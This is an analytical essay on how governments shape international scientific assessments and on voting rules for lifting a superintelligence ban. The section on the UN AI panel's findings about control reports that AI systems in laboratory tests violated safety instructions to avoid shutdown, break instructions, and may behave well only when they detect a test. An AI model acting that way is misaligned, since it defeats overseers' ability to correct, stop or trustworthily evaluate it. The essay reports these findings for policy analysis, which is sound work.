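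Like China, Germany and the United States withheld information from the group, which had asked them for unpublished intelligence on the question, according to Health Policy Watch. Venter said the intelligence reports the group had seen were speculative and rested on political opinion. Scientists therefore could not check the German and American governments' grounds for publicly suspecting a leak.

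An IPCC delegate who objects to a sentence has to give a reason, which the authors can compare with their chapters. A government that ignores a request for data gives them nothing to answer, and it can do this without attending the meeting or relying on a consensus rule. The experts can at most list what is missing, as SAGO did. Such a list puts pressure on the government, but after four years that pressure had not produced the records.

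### How much can outsiders check?

Climate scientists in many countries measure temperatures, ice and emissions, so a government that disputes the results cannot erase the measurements. In the test ban talks, access to evidence was more limited than in climate science but less limited than in the Wuhan study. Seismic waves cross borders, so Soviet stations recorded American explosions and both sides could analyse them. But each side hid how well its own detection system worked. At the 1958 conference, Fedorov announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer and gave the time of each. The Americans had planned and attempted 32, but two had failed. They concluded that he had obtained the list of tests another way, perhaps by intercepting radio messages.

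Governments could also stop the collection of new evidence. In May 1960 Soviet scientists presented a programme of seismic research to their Western colleagues. Soon afterwards a summit collapsed over an American spy flight. Tsarapkin then announced that the Soviet Union saw no need for such research on its territory, and the Soviet scientists had to back down in front of the same colleagues.

Outsiders had even less to work with in Wuhan, because they could not check from a distance which animals a market had sold in 2019 or what a laboratory had in its freezers. The companies that build frontier AI and their governments similarly hold much of the evidence about it.

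A newer panel may face the same difficulty. In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to have independent scientists study the effects of nuclear war. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against but could not block it because the Assembly decides by majority. The panel can use published research on fires, fallout and climate, but only the nuclear-armed states know what they would target and with which weapons, and the vote does not oblige them to say.

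## How much power do governments have over today's international AI assessments?

Two international bodies now assess the science of AI, and neither needs governments to approve its text. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and it published a preliminary report in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report is older. The UK government announced it at an AI summit in November 2023 and then commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. Governments have most of their influence over both bodies before the writing starts and after it ends.

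### Drafting the UN panel's rules

In September 2024, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI as part of a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact. They then had to decide how closely they would be involved in the experts' work. Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, circulated a first draft in March 2025. It paired a committee of 20 experts with a 40-member advisory committee that the General Assembly would elect, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a later version with a "Plenary on AI", a body under the Assembly that would discuss the panel's work and give it input. By June 2025, negotiators had dropped both the advisory committee and the plenary.

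| Version | Main channel for governments |
|---|---|
| First draft, March 2025 | An advisory committee of 40 that the Assembly would elect |
| Revised draft | A plenary, meeting twice a year, that would also elect ten members of the committee choosing the experts |
| Second revision, June 2025 | One discussion a year between the Assembly and the panel |
| Resolution, August 2025 | Up to two such discussions a year |

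Some outsiders had wanted governments to have much more power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a council of 40 states be able to amend the report's language, with each amendment needing a two-thirds majority. The council would also approve the final report, by the same majority if it could not reach consensus. This would have removed the single-government veto that makes IPCC sessions slow. Any 14 states could have blocked changes to the experts' text, but they could also have blocked approval of the whole report.

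In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke explains why governments ended up with so little power over the panel. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. The global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". The two sides agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance, although four of the 40 experts work mainly for big American technology firms.

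Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the drafts fit his account. His bloc's position also makes sense, since developing countries do much of their arguing over IPCC reports at the approval session. A panel without such a session gives them less say unless they are well represented among its experts.

The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules either, so, according to Oweke, they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". That left the AI panel to write its own procedures, whereas governments write the IPCC's. The panel's independence is therefore partly a result of the negotiators' failure to agree, as well as of principle.

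The UN General Assembly's final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), was stricter than its June draft in some ways. It required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the draft had only encouraged, and it allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The Assembly adopted the resolution creating the panel without a vote.

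### Forty names on one list

Anyone could apply to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. The open call ran from late September to the end of October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates (New Pages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*). The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. He had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees but did not have to choose them.

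The United States asked for a recorded vote when the list reached the General Assembly in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to Desmarais's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, she told the Assembly that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". Inquirer Plus reported that the Trump administration would instead support "like-minded nations working together".

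None of these complaints was about a scientific claim, since the panel had not yet made any. The United States objected to the UN having any role in technologies that, its delegate said, would "determine economic and strategic competition". Despite this opposition, the panel has two American members, the most the resolution allows from one country. They are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado.

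Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the man had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39, so it abstained. Voting on the whole list protects individual experts from hostile governments, but it also leaves a government with a well-founded complaint about one expert no good way to act on it.

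China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and trained staff) as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc Oweke had represented, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The United Kingdom urged the new members to agree among themselves on rules for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish those rules.

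### Who decides what the panel writes

Nothing in the resolution allows governments to review, amend or approve the panel's text. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which it presents to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations also rules out approval by its own staff, stating that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says it "exercised full discretion" over the report's contents.

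The members had to decide what to do if one of them refused to agree. Bengio described their solution to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. At the end of the writing period, each member had time to read the whole report and either sign off or decline. Nobody declined, but if anyone had, the report would have stated the disagreement at the end and kept the majority's text.

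An AI panel member who refuses to agree gets only a note at the end of the report, whereas an IPCC delegation can often get the sentence weakened. This rule has not really been tested, though, and the lack of dissent could mean that the members agreed or that they had already removed whatever would have divided them.

Ressa's remarks suggest some of both. She told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part and that members had easily agreed on the great majority of issues. But she said that 40 scientists who must agree will "build toward the center", and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". So a panel can leave out its sharper findings even when no delegate asks it to, much as climate scientists have sometimes erred towards caution on their own.

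A government could still try to influence an assessment through a member. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Ressa listed other safeguards, including ongoing disclosure of interests and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. These make interference harder, but a member who works for a state-linked institution may know what the government wants without being told. No member has a veto, so such a person could openly do no more than argue and dissent.

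Governments' comments at the same briefing suggest what they would ask for if they could edit the report. India wanted the panel to give equal attention to AI's benefits and to keep strictly to its mandate. The Group of 77 and China asked whether there would be concrete recommendations, including some for developing countries, and raised financing and technology transfer. The European Union proposed topics for shorter papers and asked how the panel handled members' ties to technology companies. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, wanted global AI governance to rest on consensus among states.

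Bengio answered that the panel does not make recommendations, because it would otherwise be "very quickly politicized". Governments had no draft to read or amend, so they argued about topics and balance. The panel published the report 12 days later, which left little time to act on their views.

### What the General Assembly still controls

The Assembly has already used its power over the mandate by limiting the panel to the "non-military domain" in the resolution. The panel therefore left out military AI and autonomous weapons, and treated chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate wherever the military is concerned. This exclusion applies to everything the panel writes until the Assembly changes the mandate, whereas a gap in the outline of an IPCC report affects only that report.

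The Assembly can reopen the panel's mandate in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The June draft said only that the Assembly would review the panel then. Under the final wording, the Assembly may consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference", so a dissatisfied majority could change or end them. A single government could not, because the Assembly can vote.

Governments also have power over appointments. The current members' terms end in February 2029, and the Assembly will have to approve any successors. An expert who wants a second term, or whose employer depends on a government, has some reason to avoid offending the states that will vote. But governments would struggle to use this power against a particular finding, because they vote years later and the Secretary-General draws up the list of candidates.

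Money may be the panel's weakest point. The resolution provides for support from the UN's existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, which donors must make publicly. In its preliminary report, the panel thanks only four donors and says it could not have done its work without them: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. They helped fund a process that included more than 60 online meetings and a three-day meeting in Madrid. Bengio used his June briefing to ask governments for more funding.

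The panel's funding does not depend on a consensus vote on a budget, so a hostile government cannot freeze it as governments nearly froze the IPCC's in 2026. But losing one or two friendly donors could do similar damage. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a favourable review by a Chinese university centre, points out that rich countries and a few foundations pay for most bodies of this kind. A government could use the same point to dismiss a later report.

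### What the panel found about control

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers topics from crop forecasts to child safety, and it includes direct warnings about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. Evidence is growing that some agents already break them, and in laboratory tests AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

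The panel also explains why testing cannot yet establish whether AI systems are safe. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some systems can also recognise when they are being tested. If a system behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Testing one agent also cannot detect risks that arise only when several agents interact.

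Researchers hope to get around this by looking inside the models. One method is to train a classifier, a simple program that sorts data into categories, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a classifier on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access than they usually have. The panel lists three basic tasks as "unsolved problems": making agents behave as intended, stopping them from deceiving evaluators, and keeping them controllable.

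These findings concern the methods for controlling AI. The panel did not conclude that any current system is beyond human control. It did no experiments, since its mandate is to synthesise existing research. It mentions superintelligence only as one of the terms people use for advanced AI, and makes no finding on whether anyone could build it safely.

In the report's press release, Bengio says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). He had warned the Assembly in June that strong evidence will always arrive late, because studies take months or years and companies release new systems without waiting for them. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can act before the evidence is good, or wait and perhaps find that it is too late.

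Line-by-line approval would very likely have changed these passages. A delegate from a country with large AI companies could have asked the authors to add examples of reliable control in existing products, or to change "reliable" to "fully reliable", and the authors would have struggled to reject either change as inaccurate.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have more access to the drafting of the Safety Report but fewer formal powers over it. The UK chose Bengio as chair, and countries can comment before publication through an Expert Advisory Panel. Under the UK Government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, a secretariat works with "the appropriate nations" to form the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

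Many advisers to the international AI safety report are government officials. The UK Government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists a director general from a Turkish ministry, a deputy head from a Swiss federal department and the chief scientific adviser of the British ministry for technology, but Spain's representative directs a research institute. An official on the panel can tell the authors what his government would dislike, as governments do in the IPCC's written review.

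According to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*, the panel's job is to "advise the Chair". The chair also makes the final decision on who joins the writing group. Bengio and his writers can therefore reject a comment without a government's consent. They still have reason to listen to governments, because under the procedures, the chair and secretariat are supposed to seek consensus when disputes arise, and the report loses some of its value if countries withdraw their support.

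| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the chair | Members elect two co-chairs | The UK government |
| Who chooses the writers | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair, with advice from the secretariat |
| Government comments on drafts | The rules provide for none | Through the advisory panel |
| Who settles the wording | The 40 members | The chair and writers, after advice |

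According to press reports, the United States did not back the 2026 edition. It was published anyway, and the UN panel cited it several times a few months later, including for the evidence dilemma and the point about developer goodwill. A government that refuses to support one report may therefore see that report's conclusions repeated in the other.

The UN panel and the Safety Report share a chair, and the panel relies partly on the Safety Report for its evidence. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation, though readers might take it that way. If the Safety Report contains a mistake, the UN panel could easily repeat it.

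### Independent, and easy to disown

The drawback of keeping governments out of the text is that none of them has agreed to it. The UN panel states in its disclaimer that nothing in the preliminary report represents the official position of any government. If a small country quotes the report to the United States or China, it cannot say that their delegates accepted the sentence, as it could with an IPCC summary. Oweke similarly warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers consider irrelevant.

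This loss is probably smaller than it looks. The United States refused to welcome the IPCC's 1.5°C report even though it had approved the summary. Its main objection to the AI panel is the UN's involvement, which a right to edit the panel's reports would not have changed. That right would also have let a government that opposes the panel weaken or block its reports.

The better argument for involving governments concerns undecided countries. Their officials are likely to understand a finding better, and perhaps trust it more, if they spend a week questioning authors about it than if they receive a finished document. Two short discussions a year with the co-chairs are a poor substitute. The Safety Report's advisory panel seems a reasonable compromise, because governments can point out errors and ask for explanations while the authors make the final decisions.

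Governments will have other chances to bargain. The UN panel prepared its preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, and promised to take the Dialogue's outcome into account. It also said it was ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States", so governments can influence what it studies next. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, in time for a second dialogue in New York that May (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*).

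The co-chairs of the New York dialogue must also hold talks for governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. Those talks will feed into the review at which the Assembly can change or end the panel's mandate. Delegates cannot rewrite the panel's findings there, but they can negotiate over whether to mention them and how warmly, as they did over the 1.5°C report in Katowice.

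## If lifting a ban needs an agreed finding, whom does a veto help?

A veto helps whoever prefers the default, which is whatever stays in force if governments can't agree on a finding. In climate policy the default is no new limits on fossil fuels, so Saudi Arabia can protect its oil exports by weakening or delaying a finding. If governments banned superintelligence until they agreed that it was safe, the ban would be the default. Delay would then hold back AI developers, and a government that wanted the technology would need the consent of every government with a veto.

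### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably". They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

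The statement is a single sentence, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign. It does not specify who would declare that a consensus exists or what share of scientists would count as broad. Read literally, it gives governments no veto, since a survey of researchers or a group of national academies could establish what scientists think. But a ban has to be a law or a treaty, and only governments can end those. They would want an official way to decide whether the condition had been met, and if they chose a body that works by consensus, each of them would get a veto.

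The public's consent is equally undefined, because nobody has proposed what poll result would justify lifting the ban. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blogger's commentary, cites the organisers' own poll, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, but that poll measures support for the ban.

*Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the condition but changes "will" to "can", so scientists must agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely. This is easier to satisfy because scientists could conclude that a safe method exists without knowing whether a particular company would follow it. "Will be done" also requires them to predict the company's conduct, and a government that wanted to block a finding could always object that nobody can predict that.

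Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have since drafted national bans, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The summary of Sanders and Casar's American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence. A separate pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Congress would have to pass another law to allow superintelligence, so the ban is again the default.

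### How a draft treaty would end the ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed international proposal. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lifting the restrictions might also require an established consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

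These conditions "remain open to debate" and appear in the explanatory text rather than in the treaty's articles. The agreement does not expire, so ending the ban would take an amendment. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, adopts amendments by consensus, so the ban stays if they disagree. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to accept them. Scher and colleagues think this protects the ban from short-term pressure to relax it. That protection lasts only while at least one of the two countries wants to keep the ban, because the council could amend the treaty without any scientific finding.

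The council and its technical staff would also make many smaller decisions. The draft bans training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little less than developers used for models near the frontier in 2025. Smaller training runs need approval if they use more than 10²² operations. The table shows what happens if either the United States or China rejects various steps.

| Proposed step | If either country refuses |
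|---|---|
| Lift the ban | The ban stays |
| Approve a training run between the two limits | The run cannot start |
| Keep an emergency cut in the training limit for more than 30 days | The old, higher limit returns |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | The inspection does not happen |
| Adopt a budget for the treaty's staff | The staff get no new budget |

A refusal keeps AI development restricted in the first two cases but weakens the restrictions in the other three. A government that could not get the ban lifted could therefore still use its veto to undermine the ban.

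The training limit is the clearest example. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computing. The draft bans the relevant research to prevent this, but some might continue in secret or by accident. The head of the technical staff could respond by lowering the limit at once. Thirty days later, either country could restore the old limit by withholding agreement.

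The veto over inspections is also worrying, since a council member under suspicion could use it to block an inspection of its own site. Under the agreement, each country would run its own intelligence effort and might find the site anyway, but intelligence work is a poor substitute for inspections.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It instead lets a majority of a 15-country council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, approve inspections and changes to the training limits. No single country could block a necessary cut to the limits. But the quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough to raise them, perhaps far enough to make the ban meaningless. Formal amendments are much harder to pass, because any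 country in the treaty can defeat one by objecting. If the council recommends an amendment, governments that stay silent for 90 days count as accepting it.

Under both drafts, a frustrated government can also leave with 12 months' notice. It must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and if it tries to build superintelligence, other countries may still act against it, by force if necessary. These terms would deter a small country more than the United States or China. A government that blocked the lifting of the ban for too long might therefore drive its rival out of the treaty, which gives it some reason to use its veto carefully.

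### Three states and one probability

To see the effect of the default, suppose three states all put the probability that a proposed superintelligence would be safe at 0.90, given the evidence, but disagree about how sure they need to be. The first would accept 0.70, the second wants 0.95 and the third wants 0.99.

| Rule | Threshold that decides | Evidence at 0.90 | Evidence at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
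| The ban ends only if all three agree to lift it | 0.99 | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| The ban ends if two of the three agree to lift it | 0.95 | Ban stays | Ban ends |
| The ban lapses unless all three agree to renew it | 0.70 | Ban ends | Ban ends |

The first and third rules both require unanimity but have opposite results. If lifting a ban needs unanimity, the most cautious state can keep it in place, but if renewing it needs unanimity, the least cautious state can end it by refusing to extend it. A temporary moratorium, like the one-year suspension of nuclear tests that Eisenhower offered in 1958, is therefore much easier to end than a permanent ban with the same membership.

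Under majority rule, the default makes no difference here. Two of the three states would vote to renew the ban whenever the probability was below 0.95, and two would vote to lift it once the probability reached 0.95. The default matters when a decision needs more than a simple majority. If the council has only two states, as in the MIRI draft, even a simple majority requires both.

A new member can raise the threshold for lifting a ban but never lower it if lifting requires unanimity, while the reverse is true if the ban lapses unless members unanimously renew it.

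A state's threshold depends on how it compares two mistakes. Let *L* be the harm from lifting the ban when the system is unsafe, and *D* the harm from keeping the ban when the system is safe. If *p* is the probability that the system is safe, lifting the ban has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*L* < *pD*, or *p* > *L*/(*L* + *D*). A state with a threshold of 0.70 considers wrongly lifting the ban a little over twice as bad as wrongly keeping it. At a threshold of 0.95 the ratio is 19, and at 0.99 it is 99.

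None of these ratios is absurd, but the higher ones are easier to defend if an unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so evidence that put the probability of safety at 0.90 would not satisfy them if "unsafe" meant extinction. They also argue that humanity could not recover from the mistake of allowing such a system. Governments that wrongly keep a ban can lift it at the next meeting, though people will have missed any benefits of a safe system in the meantime. This difference is the best argument for making the ban the default and requiring broad agreement to end it.

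The illustration assumes that states are honest about their thresholds, but nobody could check. A government privately content with 0.90 could claim to need 0.99, then agree to 0.90 in exchange for trade concessions or access to AI chips. Under a unanimity rule, every member could bargain this way, including those with no particular worries about safety.

### Many governments, small risks

Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as more governments take part, even if almost all of them act in good faith. Suppose that a finding of safety is sound, but that each government has an independent 1% chance of blocking it for some unrelated reason, such as a border dispute or an election at home. With *n* governments, the chance that nobody blocks it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

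| Governments with a veto | Chance that a sound finding passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 111, the average attendance when the IPCC approves a synthesis report | 33% |
| 195, the IPCC's full membership | 14% |

If all 195 governments tried again every year at the same odds, they would need about seven years on average to pass the finding. Repeated attempts would also help an unsound finding pass, because governments that consider it wrong would have to block it every year, while its supporters would need to succeed only once.

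This calculation must be wrong somewhere for the IPCC, because its summaries nearly always pass. For 195 governments to approve 95% of summaries, each could block only about one in 3,800. Part of the explanation is that governments' decisions are not independent. A delegate who sees that everyone else is ready to approve will hesitate to be the only one blocking, as Saudi Arabia did when it faced being named in a footnote. But the approval sessions from Madrid to Interlaken suggest that governments do object often, and that authors and chairs usually resolve the objections by changing the wording. UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook* got no approved summary in 2025, when its authors refused to do this.

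Governments would have less wording to trade in a finding that decides whether a ban ends. A summary contains hundreds of sentences, and a government that loses on one can win on another, whereas lifting a ban is a yes-or-no decision. Governments could still agree that a system was "safe under continuous monitoring" or "safe with medium confidence", but somebody would then have to decide whether that was enough to lift the ban. The alternatives are to offer objectors something outside the text or to hold a vote, as Codex did over residues of growth-promoting drugs.

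### Could unanimity make a wrong "safe" more likely?

Requiring more agreement may not make a false finding of safety less likely if voters think about what their votes will achieve, as the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). They studied juries, but the reasoning applies to any group that must agree unanimously before taking a serious step.

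Imagine 12 jurors who start out thinking guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each has private evidence that is right 80% of the time, and each wants to be 90% sure before convicting. Conviction requires a unanimous vote, so a juror with evidence of innocence changes the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict. If they are voting according to their evidence, then when her vote matters there are 11 pieces of evidence for guilt and one against. Each piece multiplies or divides the odds of guilt by four, so the odds are about a million to one and she should vote to convict despite her own evidence.

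The other jurors can work this out too. Once they all sometimes vote against their own evidence, a vote to convict is weaker evidence of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for an equilibrium, in which no juror could do better by voting differently. With these numbers, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict about 58% of the time in that equilibrium.

Applying the same figures to 12 states deciding whether a system is safe, with "safe" in place of "guilty", gives these error rates:

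| Rule and behaviour | An unsafe system passes | A safe system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each state votes on its own evidence | About 1 in 244 million | 93% |
| Unanimity, states vote strategically | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven of 12 votes, each state votes on its own evidence | 0.4% | 2% |

Strategic voting under unanimity produces both mistakes more often than a simple majority does. As the number of states grows, the chance of passing an unsafe system levels off at about 0.8% under unanimity but falls towards zero under majority rule. Under unanimity, a cautious government may approve a system because every other government's experts seem satisfied, without realising that some of those governments approved it for the same reason.

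### Do states behave like jurors?

The jurors in this model vote once, simultaneously and without discussion, but governments would argue for weeks and could read each other's evidence before voting. Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), analysed two changes that make the model more realistic. One allows jurors limited discussion before they vote. In the other, a jury that fails to agree produces a mistrial, so the case can be retried instead of ending in an acquittal. With either change, Coughlan found general conditions under which jurors do best by voting on their own evidence. Under those conditions, unanimity has a lower risk of error than any other rule.

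A failure to agree under a superintelligence ban would be fairly similar to a mistrial. The ban would continue, and governments could consider new evidence at the next meeting. A government that voted "not yet" would be asking for more time, and would have less reason to vote against its own evidence.

Discussion is a weaker safeguard, because it works best when everyone has roughly the same standard of proof. A state whose standard is 0.70 has a reason to hide a bad test result from a state whose standard is 0.99, and the stricter state has a reason to distrust any good result. Feddersen later studied how voting rules affect people's willingness to talk. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes him as concluding that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

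Neither version of the jury model includes bargaining, but a government can trade its consent for chips, money or a concession in another negotiation. The other governments can then infer even less about its evidence from its vote. If the main danger is that states will sell their votes or follow each other, calculations about strategic jurors probably understate the problem.

The assumption that governments have independent evidence is also doubtful. AI companies run most of the safety tests on their own systems, so 12 governments that rely on one company's results have closer to one piece of evidence than 12. If the company's test is flawed, they will all make the same mistake under any voting rule.

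*When Consensus Acquits*, a theoretical paper on collective verdicts, considers judges whom someone may have bribed, threatened or otherwise captured. A unanimous verdict from captured judges looks much the same as one from honest judges with overwhelming evidence. As an example of a sensible response, the paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. On this reasoning, some dissent can make a verdict more believable, because it shows that at least some judges were free to disagree.

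Few governments would accept a treaty that kept the ban in place because the vote to lift it was unanimous. But the argument shows a weakness in a council of two, where any agreement is unanimous. If the United States and China both declared superintelligence safe, other countries could not tell from the vote whether the evidence had convinced them or they both just wanted to start building it.

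## How could states racing on AI bend a finding on superintelligence safety?

Governments have never negotiated a finding on whether anyone could build superintelligence safely, so we have to judge how they might bend one from what each would gain and how governments have treated other assessments. The main states racing to have the most capable AI are the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers at about three quarters and the Chinese share at roughly 15%, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026).

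### What each state would gain

A leading state might want a finding of "safe", because lifting the ban would let it build superintelligence first. But if the ban left existing AI in use, the leader would keep its advantage while the ban lasted, so it might prefer "not safe". A trailing state might want "not safe" to hold the leader back, or "safe" if the ban was stopping it from catching up.

A hypothetical example shows how easily these preferences change. Suppose every state would lose 100 units if an unsafe superintelligence were built. If the superintelligence is safe, the state that builds it first gains 10 and its rival loses 10. The leader has an 80% chance of being first, so a race to a safe superintelligence is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to the leader and −6 to the trailing state. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence is safe, lifting the ban is worth 6*p* − 100(1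 − *p*) to the leader and −6*p* − 100(1 − *p*) to the trailing state. Each state compares this value with the value it places on the ban.

| Effect of the ban | Leader wants it lifted if *p* is above | Trailing state wants it lifted if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state gains or loses | 0.943 | Never |
| The leader keeps an advantage worth 10, at its rival's expense | Never | 0.957 |

If the ban gives neither state an advantage, the trailing state would prefer a finding of "not safe" even if it were certain that superintelligence was safe. If the ban preserves the leading state's advantage, the leading state would prefer that finding, even if it were equally certain. A government's public position on safety is therefore poor evidence of what it believes, unless one also knows what it would gain or lose from the ban.

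A state that planned to cheat on limits on superintelligence would still want its rivals to obey them. It would publicly support a finding that superintelligence is not safe, build it in secret, and try to keep inspections weak. The CIA's Scoville argued that Soviet support in 1958 for a sensitive network to detect nuclear tests was evidence against such a plan. Similarly, a state that offers thorough AI inspections is probably not planning to cheat, but resisting them doesn't show that a state is, because it may only be protecting its companies' secrets.

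States outside the race might care less about the finding than about what they could get for agreeing to it. Poorer countries risk being unable to build, inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on, according to The Next Web's account of the panel's report. They would have to take much of the evidence on trust, and could reasonably ask for money, computing power or access to models in return for their signature. Both racing states could make them offers, so they could vote for or against the finding.

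Governments already discuss AI and trade at the same meetings. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, including a new dialogue on AI, tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods, and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The list doesn't show that either side exchanged one item for another. Negotiators can also keep subjects apart. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system a few days before the summit and kept controls on chip exports out of the talks.

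### What Washington and Beijing have said

American leaders have given competition as a reason to avoid restrictions on AI. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That same month, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development and warned about China.

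Many of these statements were replies to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in three steps:

- AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

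*AIPolitics 29*, a political newsletter, reports that David Sacks, who had built the administration's hands-off approach to AI, answered "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, 2026). He told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone else's permission. At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous models. Axios reported that Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

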